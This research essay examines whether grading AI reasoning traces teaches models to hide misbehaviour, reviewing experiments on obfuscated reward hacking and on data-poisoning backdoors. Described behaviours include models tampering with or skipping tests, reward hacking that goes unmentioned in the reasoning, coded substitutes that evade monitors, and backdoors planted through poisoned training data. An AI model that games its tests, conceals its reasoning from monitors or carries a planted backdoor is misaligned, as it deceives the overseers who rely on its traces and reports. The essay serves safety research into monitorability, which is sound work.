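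A model may fail the instructions to avoid a relevant word because it needs the word to solve the problem. A grader that penalised the word would then work against the reward for a correct answer. But the model may also fail merely because it usually thinks in those terms, and a reward could change that. OpenAI did not test whether fine-tuning or targeted RL would raise the controllability scores. It did warn that direct training pressure on the reasoning trace could make a model harder to monitor even if its controllability stayed low.

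## The case that a small fraction can be enough

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which reported the first experiment to demonstrate obfuscation. When they penalised a model for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Worries about the 2026 incidents start from this result, although the experiment's penalty was far heavier than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed.

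### Cheating without admitting it

The paper first shows that a monitor catches more reward hacking when it can read an unpenalised reasoning trace. While OpenAI was training its most advanced reasoning model at the time, it used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for reward hacking in coding tasks. The model in training had found two tricks that worked almost everywhere. It could exit the program before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that made the testing framework skip them. A monitor given both the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of these hacks, while one given only the actions caught 60%.

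For the penalty experiment, the team trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. In each task, the model had to make failing tests pass in a small codebase. The prompt told the model not to edit the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers reversed its changes to the tests. This time, GPT-4o read only the trace.

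OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded only for passing tests. The model soon learned to tamper with the tests and wrote openly about doing so in its reasoning trace. Halfway through training, a monitor that read the trace caught nearly all the cheating. A second model earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its trace. This model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the trace reads like ordinary debugging, and then the model replaces a test's check with a line that does nothing.

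To compare the two models fairly, the researchers let each retry a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a trace. Early in training, the penalised model's accepted solutions contained more honest work than the other model's and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating in its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the other model's rate stayed low. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on reasoning traces, and to use even light pressure with "extreme caution", because in practice it would be hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

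The grader in this experiment read the trace in every episode for one kind of thought, and a single flag reduced the model's reward to zero. Even so, no extra hidden cheating appeared in the first quarter of the run. The experiment shows that grading traces can cause obfuscation, but not whether much less grading would.

### How quickly traces change

Later experiments give a rough idea of how large a fraction is enough. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built a smaller version of OpenAI's set-up. Their seven-billion-parameter model wrote short programs and could see two of the three tests for each. It could cheat by writing code that passed only those two. The researchers had first fine-tuned it on examples of such code so that it would try both cheating and solving the task properly. Passing the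 visible tests earned one point, and the monitor's verdict on the reasoning trace could change the reward by two points.

Cheating declined for about 400 training steps, then returned with innocent-looking traces. The batch size was 64, with 16 attempts per group, so 400 steps is about 26,000 attempts if the batch size counts attempts, or 410,000 if it counts tasks.

Anwar and colleagues also found that adding a reward for traces that made the model's answer more predictable largely prevented the obfuscation, even with the monitor's penalty still in place. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also reports gains from this kind of training that longer traces do not explain. Monitorability is therefore less fragile than it seemed from the 2025 result, at least when a developer deliberately protects it.

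Some features of a reasoning trace change much faster. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) used a simple text search to penalise particular words. In one task, a model answered questions about what the characters in a story believed, and lost reward for using certain characters' names in its reasoning. It began to replace the names with substitutes, such as nicknames, and did the same with names it had not seen in training. The researchers tested the model every 96 steps, or roughly every 400 attempts, and the substitutes began to spread almost immediately.

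In a second, harder task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails". In successful runs it invented a code, such as "R" and "L", and relied on it. When the researchers forced a fixed letter into the start of the trace, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, little better than guessing. But the model found a code within six hours in only one of three runs in the main experiment.

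Other changes may not happen at all. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to train a small model to reason in a way readers could not follow, by giving credit for correct answers only when the trace was illegible enough. The model learned to fool a weak classifier. Against a stronger one, it never learned illegible reasoning that worked, even with ten times as much training as it had needed to fool the weak one. The amount of training needed to damage a model's reasoning therefore depends on the kind of damage. Dropping a word is much easier to learn than inventing a private language, and the worrying case in the 2026 incidents is closer to dropping a word.

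### Redwood's argument from scale

All these experiments graded every trace, whereas the companies graded a few per cent. But Redwood Research argues that frontier training runs are so large that a few per cent of one, or even a tiny fraction of that, could contain more training than a whole published experiment.

Redwood treats OpenAI's comparison of graders as only an upper limit on the pressure. If small effects add up over a long training run, pressure below that limit could still change the traces. If the change affected only one rare kind of thought, OpenAI's monitorability score might stay the same.

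Redwood's rare-thought scenario combines these possibilities. In it, the grader penalises only mentions of a power-seeking goal, which affects 15 of every million episodes, or 0.0015% of the run. The estimate of 1.5 billion tokens under pressure comes from a separate footnote, in which access to the trace changes 1% of the affected grader's verdicts. That amounts to 0.015% of an assumed ten trillion tokens. For a run of the same size, the rare-thought scenario would involve only 150 million. Redwood also remarks that the run might exceed nearly all published research even after scaling down. That remark uses the 0.015% figure, so it fits the footnote better than the scenario.

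### How large the run would have to be

The figure of ten trillion tokens is a guess, and tokens may be the wrong unit. An episode in a frontier run can be very long but may still end in one score. The table shows how many episodes each calculation implies under different assumptions.

| Assumed training run | Episodes in total | Rare thought penalised (0.0015%) | 1% of affected verdicts changed (0.015%) |
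|---|---|---|---|
| Size of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run | 5.3 million | about 80 | about 800 |
| Ten trillion tokens, 20,000 per episode | 500 million | 7,500 | 75,000 |
| Ten trillion tokens, 2,000 per episode | 5 billion | 75,000 | 750,000 |

In the experiment by Anwar and colleagues, hidden cheating took hold after 26,000 to 410,000 attempts. If those attempts averaged 500 tokens, they contained at most about 205 million tokens, and the footnote's 1.5 billion would be at least seven times as many. But at 20,000 tokens per episode, 1.5 billion tokens is only 75,000 episodes, which falls within the experiment's range of attempts. The rare-thought scenario would have 7,500 episodes, which is below that range but still far more than the few hundred attempts after which substitutes for names began to appear.

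Redwood's claim about scale is plausible, but it depends on assumptions that only OpenAI can check. OpenAI's grading experiments largely answer the objection for the properties they covered, but they don't show how quickly a rare admission would disappear. Redwood also points out that frontier runs start from a more capable model than most published experiments do, and a more capable model might need fewer examples.

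### Whether small pushes add up

Redwood's linear rule measures the trace's influence by its share of the spread in rewards. Under this rule, a weak influence on many episodes has the same effect as a strong influence on proportionally fewer. This is because the update in the most basic form of reinforcement learning is proportional to the reward. If the reward is a task score minus a small deduction for the trace, the update also has one part from each. Ten thousand small updates in the same direction then move the model as far as one update ten thousand times as large.

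Soubki and colleagues offer some support for this from an artificial setting. They added up the changes that the Price equation predicted over repeated GRPO updates, and the total closely followed the trait's actual path. Small changes can accumulate into large ones, even in a trait that is not part of the reward.

But the other episodes also affect which habits the model learns. Suppose the grader can read the trace in 1.5% of episodes, and there it deducts a full point from every trace that contains a certain thought. Averaged over the run, the penalty for the thought is 0.015 points. If attempts containing the thought score just 0.02 points higher in the other 98.5% of episodes, because thinking that way helps with the task, the benefit averages 0.0197 points. That exceeds the penalty, so the thought would become more common. A thought that doesn't help with the task would have no benefit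 to offset the penalty, and one that accompanies slightly lower scores would become less common even without the grader.

The penalty for drifting from a reference model, which many training methods include, can also stop small pushes from accumulating. In the standard theory, after unlimited training, a rare feature's probability equals its original probability multiplied by

exp(−average deduction ÷ *β*)

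where *β* is the strength of the drift penalty. For the average deduction of 0.015, a *β* of 0.1 would reduce the thought by only 14%, however long training continued. With the 0.001 that Skaf and colleagues used in their coin task, the thought would practically vanish. Earlier work on training against detectors, which *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarises, found both honest and obfuscating models, depending on the strength of the detector's penalty and of the drift penalty.

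GRPO departs from the linear rule in the opposite direction, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If 16 attempts at a task would all earn the same score but the grader marks one down, that attempt gets an advantage of about −3.9, whether it lost a hundredth of a point or a whole point. In a group where half the attempts pass and half fail, losing a hundredth of a point changes the advantage by only about 0.02. Even a small deduction could therefore have a large effect on tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough about their algorithms to show whether this applies to their training runs.

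Applying Redwood's rule to the review's own numbers also suggests that counting changed verdicts, as the footnote does, may understate the pressure. If half of all attempts pass, and reading the trace turns 1% of the verdicts from pass to fail, the standard deviation of those changes is about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the rewards. By Redwood's rule, the trace would then count for a fifth of the training signal in the affected episodes, rather than a hundredth. These complications make the linear rule a reasonable first guess that could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

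### Whether one habit can vanish unnoticed

Even strong pressure on a rare thought might not show in a general score. OpenAI's score averages over evaluations of fairly common behaviour, so a thought that occurs once in a thousand traces would hardly affect it. GPT-5.5 became harder to monitor on one kind of question while its average score stayed stable. A model can also easily stop mentioning a power-seeking goal, since it rarely needs to mention one to complete a task.

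The word-penalty experiments suggest that such a loss might not stay so narrow. When Skaf and colleagues penalised some names, the model also stopped using others. If a penalty on one kind of admission spread to admissions in general, the harm would be greater, but the monitorability tests would be more likely to reveal it. The scenario requires the suppression to be both effective and confined to thoughts that the tests miss.

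Eliminating a thought is also harder than making it less frequent, because a grader can penalise the thought only when it occurs. In a simple model, each penalty lowers the log-odds of the thought by the same small amount. Penalties become rarer as the thought does, so reducing the thought to a tenth of its original rate takes nine times as many episodes as halving it. Weak pressure might therefore make admissions less frequent without eliminating them.

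Someone might also have noticed the admissions before they faded. Redwood thinks OpenAI's staff, or the models it uses to search for anomalies, may have read enough traces to know that the model was not mentioning alarming goals in even one of every thousand. It is less confident that they would have noticed the loss of something milder. Redwood also considers a grader that mostly ignores the trace but shifts its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. If this did dangerous damage, Redwood expects that the monitorability score would probably show it.

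Redwood considered about 80% of its concern answered and put the chance that the models had learned to suppress worrying thoughts at only about 3%. The low figure makes sense, because this would require the model to have had such thoughts and written them down, the grader to have punished them often enough to matter, and nobody to have noticed. If all of this happened, OpenAI would lose evidence about the model's motives. The model could also misbehave in subtle ways, and later models that learn from its outputs could pick up the problem.

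### Grading near the end of training

So far we have counted every episode equally, but timing may also matter, as Redwood Research argued about the first error in training Claude Opus 4.6. That error affected under 0.01% of episodes, which would be at most about 530 episodes in a run the size of R1-Zero's and at most 50,000 in a run of 500 million.

Grading late in training leaves little time to reverse a change, and it may also give the grader more to penalise. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the unpenalised model cheated more as training went on and wrote about it more openly, so a grader would have found few admissions at the start and many later. Skaf and colleagues began penalising words only after training had started, because a model that could already solve the task seemed more likely to find a way around the ban. But Baker's penalised model trained under the penalty for about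 a quarter of its training before hidden cheating rose sharply, which makes it doubtful that a short final stretch of grading could teach a new way of hiding, though it could more easily remove a sentence the model didn't need to write.

The timing of the grading matters more if later training would restore the thought it suppressed. Words such as "heads" and "tails" help a model solve the coin task, and Skaf and colleagues kept penalizing them when they banned further words, so that the model would not start using them again. Similarly, if a grader suppressed a useful doubt early in training, the task reward could bring it back, whereas a late suppression might survive into the released model. A passing remark about power has little use in most tasks, so later training would be unlikely to restore it, and even early grading could remove it permanently.

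## The case that other routes shape reasoning more than the graded fraction

In the great majority of a model's training, no grader reads the reasoning trace. Some researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, think this training matters more to how recent models reason, and that the episodes in which a grader does read the trace are a minor cause. If they are right, a company could keep every trace away from its graders and still end up with traces that reveal little.

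### Spillover from the output

Two related projects tested whether a grader that reads only the output changes the trace in practice, as the shared weights would suggest.

The research note *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes RL in toy environments that penalized some property of the model's output. The penalty also suppressed that property in the reasoning trace, even when it was relevant to the task. For example, a model penalized for mentioning in its output that it had cheated in a certain way also left this out of its reasoning.

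In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (2025), Drori and colleagues extended this work to three environments with a common design. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and loses some of it if a text search or a language model finds an unwanted property in the output. The researchers run the same check on the trace, but the result doesn't affect the reward. If the reward is high at the end of training and the check rarely finds the property in the traces, the penalty has spilled over to them. This happened in all three environments.

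In the simplest form of RL, the output penalty *P* (a negative number) contributes two terms to the update:

*P* × ∇ log π(trace) + *P* × ∇ log π(output | trace)

Each ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that piece of text more likely. The first term makes traces that lead to penalised outputs less likely. Drori and colleagues propose a remedy called reward targeting, which deletes this term so that the penalty acts only on how the model writes its output after finishing the trace. Habits can still carry over through the shared weights, so they added a second remedy to address this. Compared with regular training, the remedies made the traces easier to monitor in two of the three environments, with equal or better task performance.

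Spillover from grading outputs could outweigh direct grading of the trace. Suppose a grader deducts one point whenever the output admits to a shortcut, and the output admits it half the time if the trace mentions the shortcut and 10% of the time otherwise. Mentioning the shortcut in the trace then lowers the score by 0.4 points on average, although nobody graded the trace. A grader that reads traces in 8% of episodes and deducts one point for each mention would lower the score by only 0.08 points when averaged over the run. The two penalties would be equal if the output grader were used in a fifth of the episodes. A grader that only runs unit tests deducts nothing for an admission, so the comparison depends on how much of the run uses graders that penalize admissions.

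It is unclear how well the toy results apply to frontier models. A commenter on the research note pointed out that its model, Qwen3-4B, is small and may not distinguish its reasoning from its output, in which case we should expect strong spillover. A model that does distinguish them might show less. Some researchers suspect that Claude models don't distinguish them sharply, which would fit the relatively high controllability of earlier Claude models. However, newer ones score lower on controllability, and spillover could be a cause of the blurred distinction rather than a result of it.

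Greenblatt adds that some models do part of their reasoning in their output. For example, an agent working on a long task may write several paragraphs of plans between its actions, outside the section set aside for reasoning. Ordinary graders can read those paragraphs, but the companies' percentages don't count them because they only record access to the reasoning section. A model with a reported exposure of zero could therefore have had much of its reasoning graded.

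### Habits inherited from older models

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before RL, and these examples may be reasoning traces written by an earlier model. Fine-tuning makes every token of an example more likely, so the new model picks up the older model's way of reasoning, including what it tends to leave out. If a training error led one model to omit something from its reasoning, a successor could inherit the omission even if the successor's graders had no access to its traces.

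Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have described this practice in some detail. DeepSeek built R1's first training examples from the outputs of R1-Zero, which it processed and filtered for readability. After a round of RL, it collected new traces and discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Alibaba filtered the first examples for Qwen3 to exclude traces that showed guesswork, contradicted their final answers or made no sense. Zhipu AI trained three models for GLM-4.5, one each for reasoning, chat and agent tasks, then trained a single model to imitate all three.

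Such filters can have much the same effect as a grader that reads the trace. Alibaba presumably wanted to remove lucky answers, but admissions of guessing are useful to a monitor. If 10% of the traces admit to a guess and the filter removes nine tenths of those, only about 1.1% of the remaining traces contain an admission. The new model then learns from traces that nearly all sound confident. Similarly, if a flawed test lets some cheating through and a language model filters out the traces that discuss it openly, the remaining examples could train the new model to cheat without mentioning it.

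Some developers also train the trace directly and heavily. MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained the traces of its M1 model against a reward model that favoured long reasoning, and repeatedly had to recalibrate the reward model when M1 exploited this. Accidental exposure in a few per cent of episodes looks minor by comparison. In an online debate about why Claude's traces read like ordinary English, one participant similarly doubted that sending some traces to a grader with no instructions about them would improve readability more than DeepSeek's deliberate fine-tuning.

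These companies' methods are only a rough guide to what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Claude Mythos Preview learned partly from filtered transcripts of older models, so inheritance was at least possible. Another participant in the debate guessed that, because of spillover and inheritance, Anthropic has never had a model without significant training on its reasoning.

OpenAI has tested inheritance more directly. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that training on model-generated data can increase controllability. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that models fine-tuned on the traces of a more controllable teacher became more controllable. This shows that a general property of the teacher's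 reasoning can pass to the student through its traces. It doesn't show that the student would inherit the omission of one rare thought as easily, although nothing in fine-tuning trains the student to put back what its examples lack.

### Rewards that don't match the instructions

Ordinary RL can also produce misbehaviour that never appears in the trace. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied rewards for something other than the task in the prompt. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one on the correct reward and one on the wrong reward. Both rewards depended only on the output. A monitor read the task and the trace, then judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

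| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the wrong reward paid for | Outputs that followed the wrong reward | Monitorability (g-mean2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Judging | Scores for two responses that people liked equally | Favouring the Gemini model's response over the Claude model's | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | Code that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

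The ranges cover three open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The table's version of g-mean2 also corrects for outputs that would have broken the instructions anyway. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the attempts in which a model followed the wrong reward. In the length task, the models mostly discussed in their traces how to stay within the limit, but their responses could then run to three times that length.

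In Baker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the unpenalised model wrote openly about its cheating. This may be because tampering with a test suite takes several planned steps, whereas a model can write too much, or favour one company's answers, without reasoning about it first. Yan and Hewitt's results are therefore probably most relevant to simple biases.

The models had no earlier habit of admitting to the behaviour, and RL taught the behaviour without the admission, so these results also don't show obfuscation in the usual sense. But a monitor reading the trace misses the behaviour either way, and a developer who finds misbehaviour that the trace doesn't mention can't conclude that a grader taught the model to leave it out.

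One objection to using this experiment to play down the graded fraction is that the wrong reward applied in every episode, while a frontier run probably mixes some faulty tasks with many sound ones. Critics of the experiments on graded traces likewise object that the share of episodes affected was far higher than in real training. If results from affecting 100% of episodes can't be applied to grading 8% of them, they also can't be applied to a run in which a few per cent of the tasks have faulty rewards.

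Anwar and colleagues compared the effects of ordinary task rewards and direct grading by a monitor. Besides their programming tasks, they trained models on maths problems and on proofs in the formal language Lean, both with loopholes that a model could exploit. In these two environments, the task reward alone sharply reduced the monitor's accuracy. The traces read like real work, with correct intermediate steps, but the output then used the loophole. Adding a penalty from the monitor made the traces even less revealing in all three environments. So ordinary rewards could cause much of the loss in monitoring accuracy without any direct grading.

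RL can also cause language drift, the spread of odd or seemingly meaningless wording in reasoning traces. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proves that RL with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks of the answer, puts no limit on this drift, whereas fine-tuning on examples does. In the experiments, drift appeared when models learned new tasks rather than tasks the base model could already solve. Koller also proves that limiting drift limits the reward the model can earn. The first proof shows only that drift is possible, not how much a given run will produce. But in a run at the limits of a model's ability, traces could become harder to read even if no grader ever sees them.

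### The choice of training tasks

Ordinary RL sometimes makes traces easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) measured this in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* for two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained copies with GRPO on different kinds of tasks, rewarding only accuracy and format, and tested them mostly on questions with added hints. The table gives the average gain in g-mean2 across the two models.

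| Training tasks | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best score from the first 300 steps, so it slightly overstates results for the early phase. Still, the rows differ considerably, and training on a subject did not reliably improve monitorability in that subject. When Qwen3-4B trained on science questions, its monitorability fell slightly on science and significantly on code.

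Instruction-following tasks, in which the model must satisfy explicit constraints, also helped when they came last. Xiong and colleagues trained on everything else for 600 steps and then on instruction following for another 600. The peak score of Qwen3-4B was 0.639, compared with 0.542 for the copy that never saw such tasks. For the smaller model, the scores were 0.566 and 0.420. (The copies with the extra stage also trained for longer in total, which may account for some of the gain.)

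The gains came with more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. Improvements in ability didn't explain them, since the two were often unrelated and sometimes moved in opposite directions. There was also little sign that the answers had come to depend more on the traces. This may limit the gains' value, because a model that pays closer attention to its prompt is more likely to mention a hint it found there, but it wouldn't necessarily be more open about a motive of its own.

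Effect sizes matter most when interpreting the companies' incidents. Switching from science to instruction following changed the early gain by 0.11. If a developer changed its mix of tasks between two models and also accidentally exposed some traces to grading, the change of tasks could easily hide a grading effect of a few hundredths, or cause a decline that someone might blame on the grading.

### RL, controllability and reasoning without writing

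Pachocki and colleagues also found in their November study that RL can increase controllability, whereas in OpenAI's March study more RL training was associated with lower controllability. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on the model and the tasks. The sharpest decline in the March study was in a small maths-only model, while the November increase, according to Yong and colleagues, appeared during RL in models of the GPT-6 Astra class. So one can't assume that the ungraded 92% of a run will undo whatever the graded 8% taught.

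The study's second proxy for monitorability was how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning. This ability improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

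draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes the text through the same layers several times and so can do more work before writing each token. Astra's system card, which *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes, reports that its traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

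The trend may not be limited to one company. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

A model that can do more reasoning without writing it out needs its written trace less, regardless of what its graders read. The size of this effect is hard to compare with that of grading, because greater ability reduces the need to write reasoning out, while grading probably acts on the habit. The two effects can compound, because as a model needs its trace for less of its reasoning, more of what it writes is only habit, which grading can easily remove.

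### Why the graded share still matters

Accidental grading can do harm even if most changes in reasoning come from other routes. Suppose other changes reduce the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches from 80% to 60%, and accidental grading reduces it further to 55%. The grading accounts for only a fifth of the decline, but it lets through an extra 5% of the misbehaviour and was much easier to avoid than the other changes. Redwood Research called the exposure of Mythos Preview's traces directly harmful because it reduced confidence in the model's reasoning. OpenAI's own results were reassuring, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, so it kept its policy of avoiding such grading.

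Google has published evidence that direct pressure can matter more than indirect pressure. The safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

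Output rewards and shared weights were also present in the second run, so mentions should have declined there too if spillover were always the larger cause. Google's result suggests that which cause is larger varies between set-ups. It doesn't show what happens when a grader sees only a few per cent of the traces, because it compares a run under direct pressure with one that had none.

Inheritance between models also complicates the claim that graded episodes are a minor cause. If grading in 8% of one model's episodes teaches it to leave something out, and its transcripts then help to train the next model, all of those transcripts may have the same omission. Someone studying the second model would attribute the habit to fine-tuning on old transcripts, and would be right about the immediate cause, even though the habit began with the graded episodes.

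The effects of the graded fraction and the other routes are hard to separate in GPT-5.5. OpenAI says the grading error did not affect this model, yet its traces became less open about the influence of patients' suggested diagnoses. That is some evidence for the other routes, but it is weaker if GPT-5.5 learned from the traces of GPT-5.4 models, which the error did affect, because it may then have inherited some of the damage.

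The same problem limits OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5.4 Instant without the grading. If both versions started from a model that had learned from graded traces, both would have any habit it passed on, and comparing them would reveal only what the last round of grading added. Spillover would also be present in both. The comparison can still measure the effect of the latest error, but neither version shows how the model would have reasoned without any pressure.

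Random variation between runs adds to the difficulty. Yan and Hewitt repeated each of their experiments with three random seeds, which change only details such as the order of the data. For one model on the coding task, the mean monitorability and its standard deviation across seeds were both 0.27. Larger runs may vary less, but if they vary even a tenth as much, comparing a single pair of runs couldn't reliably detect an effect of 0.02 or 0.03.

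## Number or share: what poisoning experiments show

OpenAI and Anthropic report their errors mainly as percentages. A percentage is the right measure if the rest of the training dilutes the affected part, because 1% of a run then has the same effect whether the run contains a million episodes or a billion. If it doesn't, the number of affected episodes matters instead, and 1% of a billion episodes is ten million. Security researchers have studied a version of this question, whether the share or the number matters, in data-poisoning experiments.

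Poisoning means altering part of a model's training data to plant a behaviour, and the poisoning rate is the share of the data that is altered. The planted behaviour is often a backdoor, which means the model acts normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. Researchers plant backdoors in their own models and measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the behaviour. They can vary the amounts of poisoned and ordinary data separately, which no outsider can do with a frontier training run.

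### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments on poisoning pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested a fixed number of documents instead. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data at random. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

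To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high for gibberish, and an increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The team repeated each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

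The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. Dividing this by the number of tokens in each model's training data gives the poisoning rate.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

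If the share had determined success, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out the dilution. To check, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data, and the attack worked about equally well. They also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, adding a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The model needed more of them when each update contained many, perhaps because it has to learn the behaviour over several separate steps. If RL works the same way, a model could learn more from graded episodes scattered across a run than from the same number concentrated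 in a few updates.

Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The threshold of 250 documents also applies only to this one behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a four-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the threshold was much higher. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports no clear pattern across behaviours and model sizes. For example, a backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but not at 7 or 70 billion.

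### When ordinary data does matter

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. The equation they fitted to these runs gives an increase of only three or four, though they warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

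Training settings had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 examples instead of 20 when the team cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its original value.

Ordinary data weakened the backdoor when it contradicted the planted behaviour. The team took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned from 90 or 180 poisoned examples to switch to German, and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 of the new examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Tens of thousands of unrelated examples had failed to prevent the backdoor.

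When Llama saw all the poisoned examples first, training on 100,000 unrelated examples afterward also reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. This supports the concern that an error near the end of training, like the first one in Claude Opus 4.6, leaves little further training to undo it. But poison at the end worked well only with a constant learning rate and at least about 100 examples. When the learning rate fell steadily, as it does in many runs, the final updates were too small for late poison to have much effect. So the harm from a late grading error depends on Anthropic's learning-rate schedule, which is not public.

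### Poisoning human feedback

In these experiments, the attacker writes the text that the model learns to imitate, whereas in RL the model writes the text and an attacker can influence only the tasks or the scores. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an older form of RL in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Rando and Tramèr added a trigger to some conversations and reversed the preference labels so that the harmful response was marked as better.

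Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, reduced a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on triggered conversations from 73% to 43%, so it scored the harmful response higher than the safe one more than half the time. But the language model trained on the reward model's scores learned the backdoor only when the poisoning rate reached about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. The result was similar for language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

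The gap exists partly because a reward model can reward a harmful response only after the language model has produced one, and a model that usually refuses rarely does. More poison helped by making the reward model more confident and by giving the language model more triggered prompts on which to try a harmful response.

The same two steps apply when a grader is biased by accident. The first can happen without anyone corrupting the grader, because instructions about good conduct may lead it to give lower scores to attempts that admit cheating. The second still requires the model to admit cheating in some attempts and not in others. Evidence that a grader is biased is therefore only weak evidence that the model has changed.

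Rando and Tramèr also found a hint that the share matters more than the number. At a poisoning rate of 3%, one pass through the data failed to implant the backdoor. Two passes worked, but less well than one pass at 5%, even though they included more triggered prompts (about 2,550, compared with 2,130). But the comparison is confounded because the second pass repeated the same prompts and the reward model in the 3% run was less corrupted to begin with. Its accuracy on triggered conversations was 38%, compared with 28% at a rate of 5%, and a second pass of RL could not change that.

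### Poisoning RL with verifiable rewards

A more recent experiment points to the opposite conclusion. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data for RL in which a program checks the answers, but left the checker unchanged. They mixed 200 poisoned tasks into sets of 8,000 maths, 13,000 science or 10,000 coding problems, a poisoning rate of about 2%. In the poisoned tasks, the model could earn the reward for a correct answer only if it also complied with a harmful request. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the share of harmful responses to requests containing the backdoor trigger rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 84% after training on maths.

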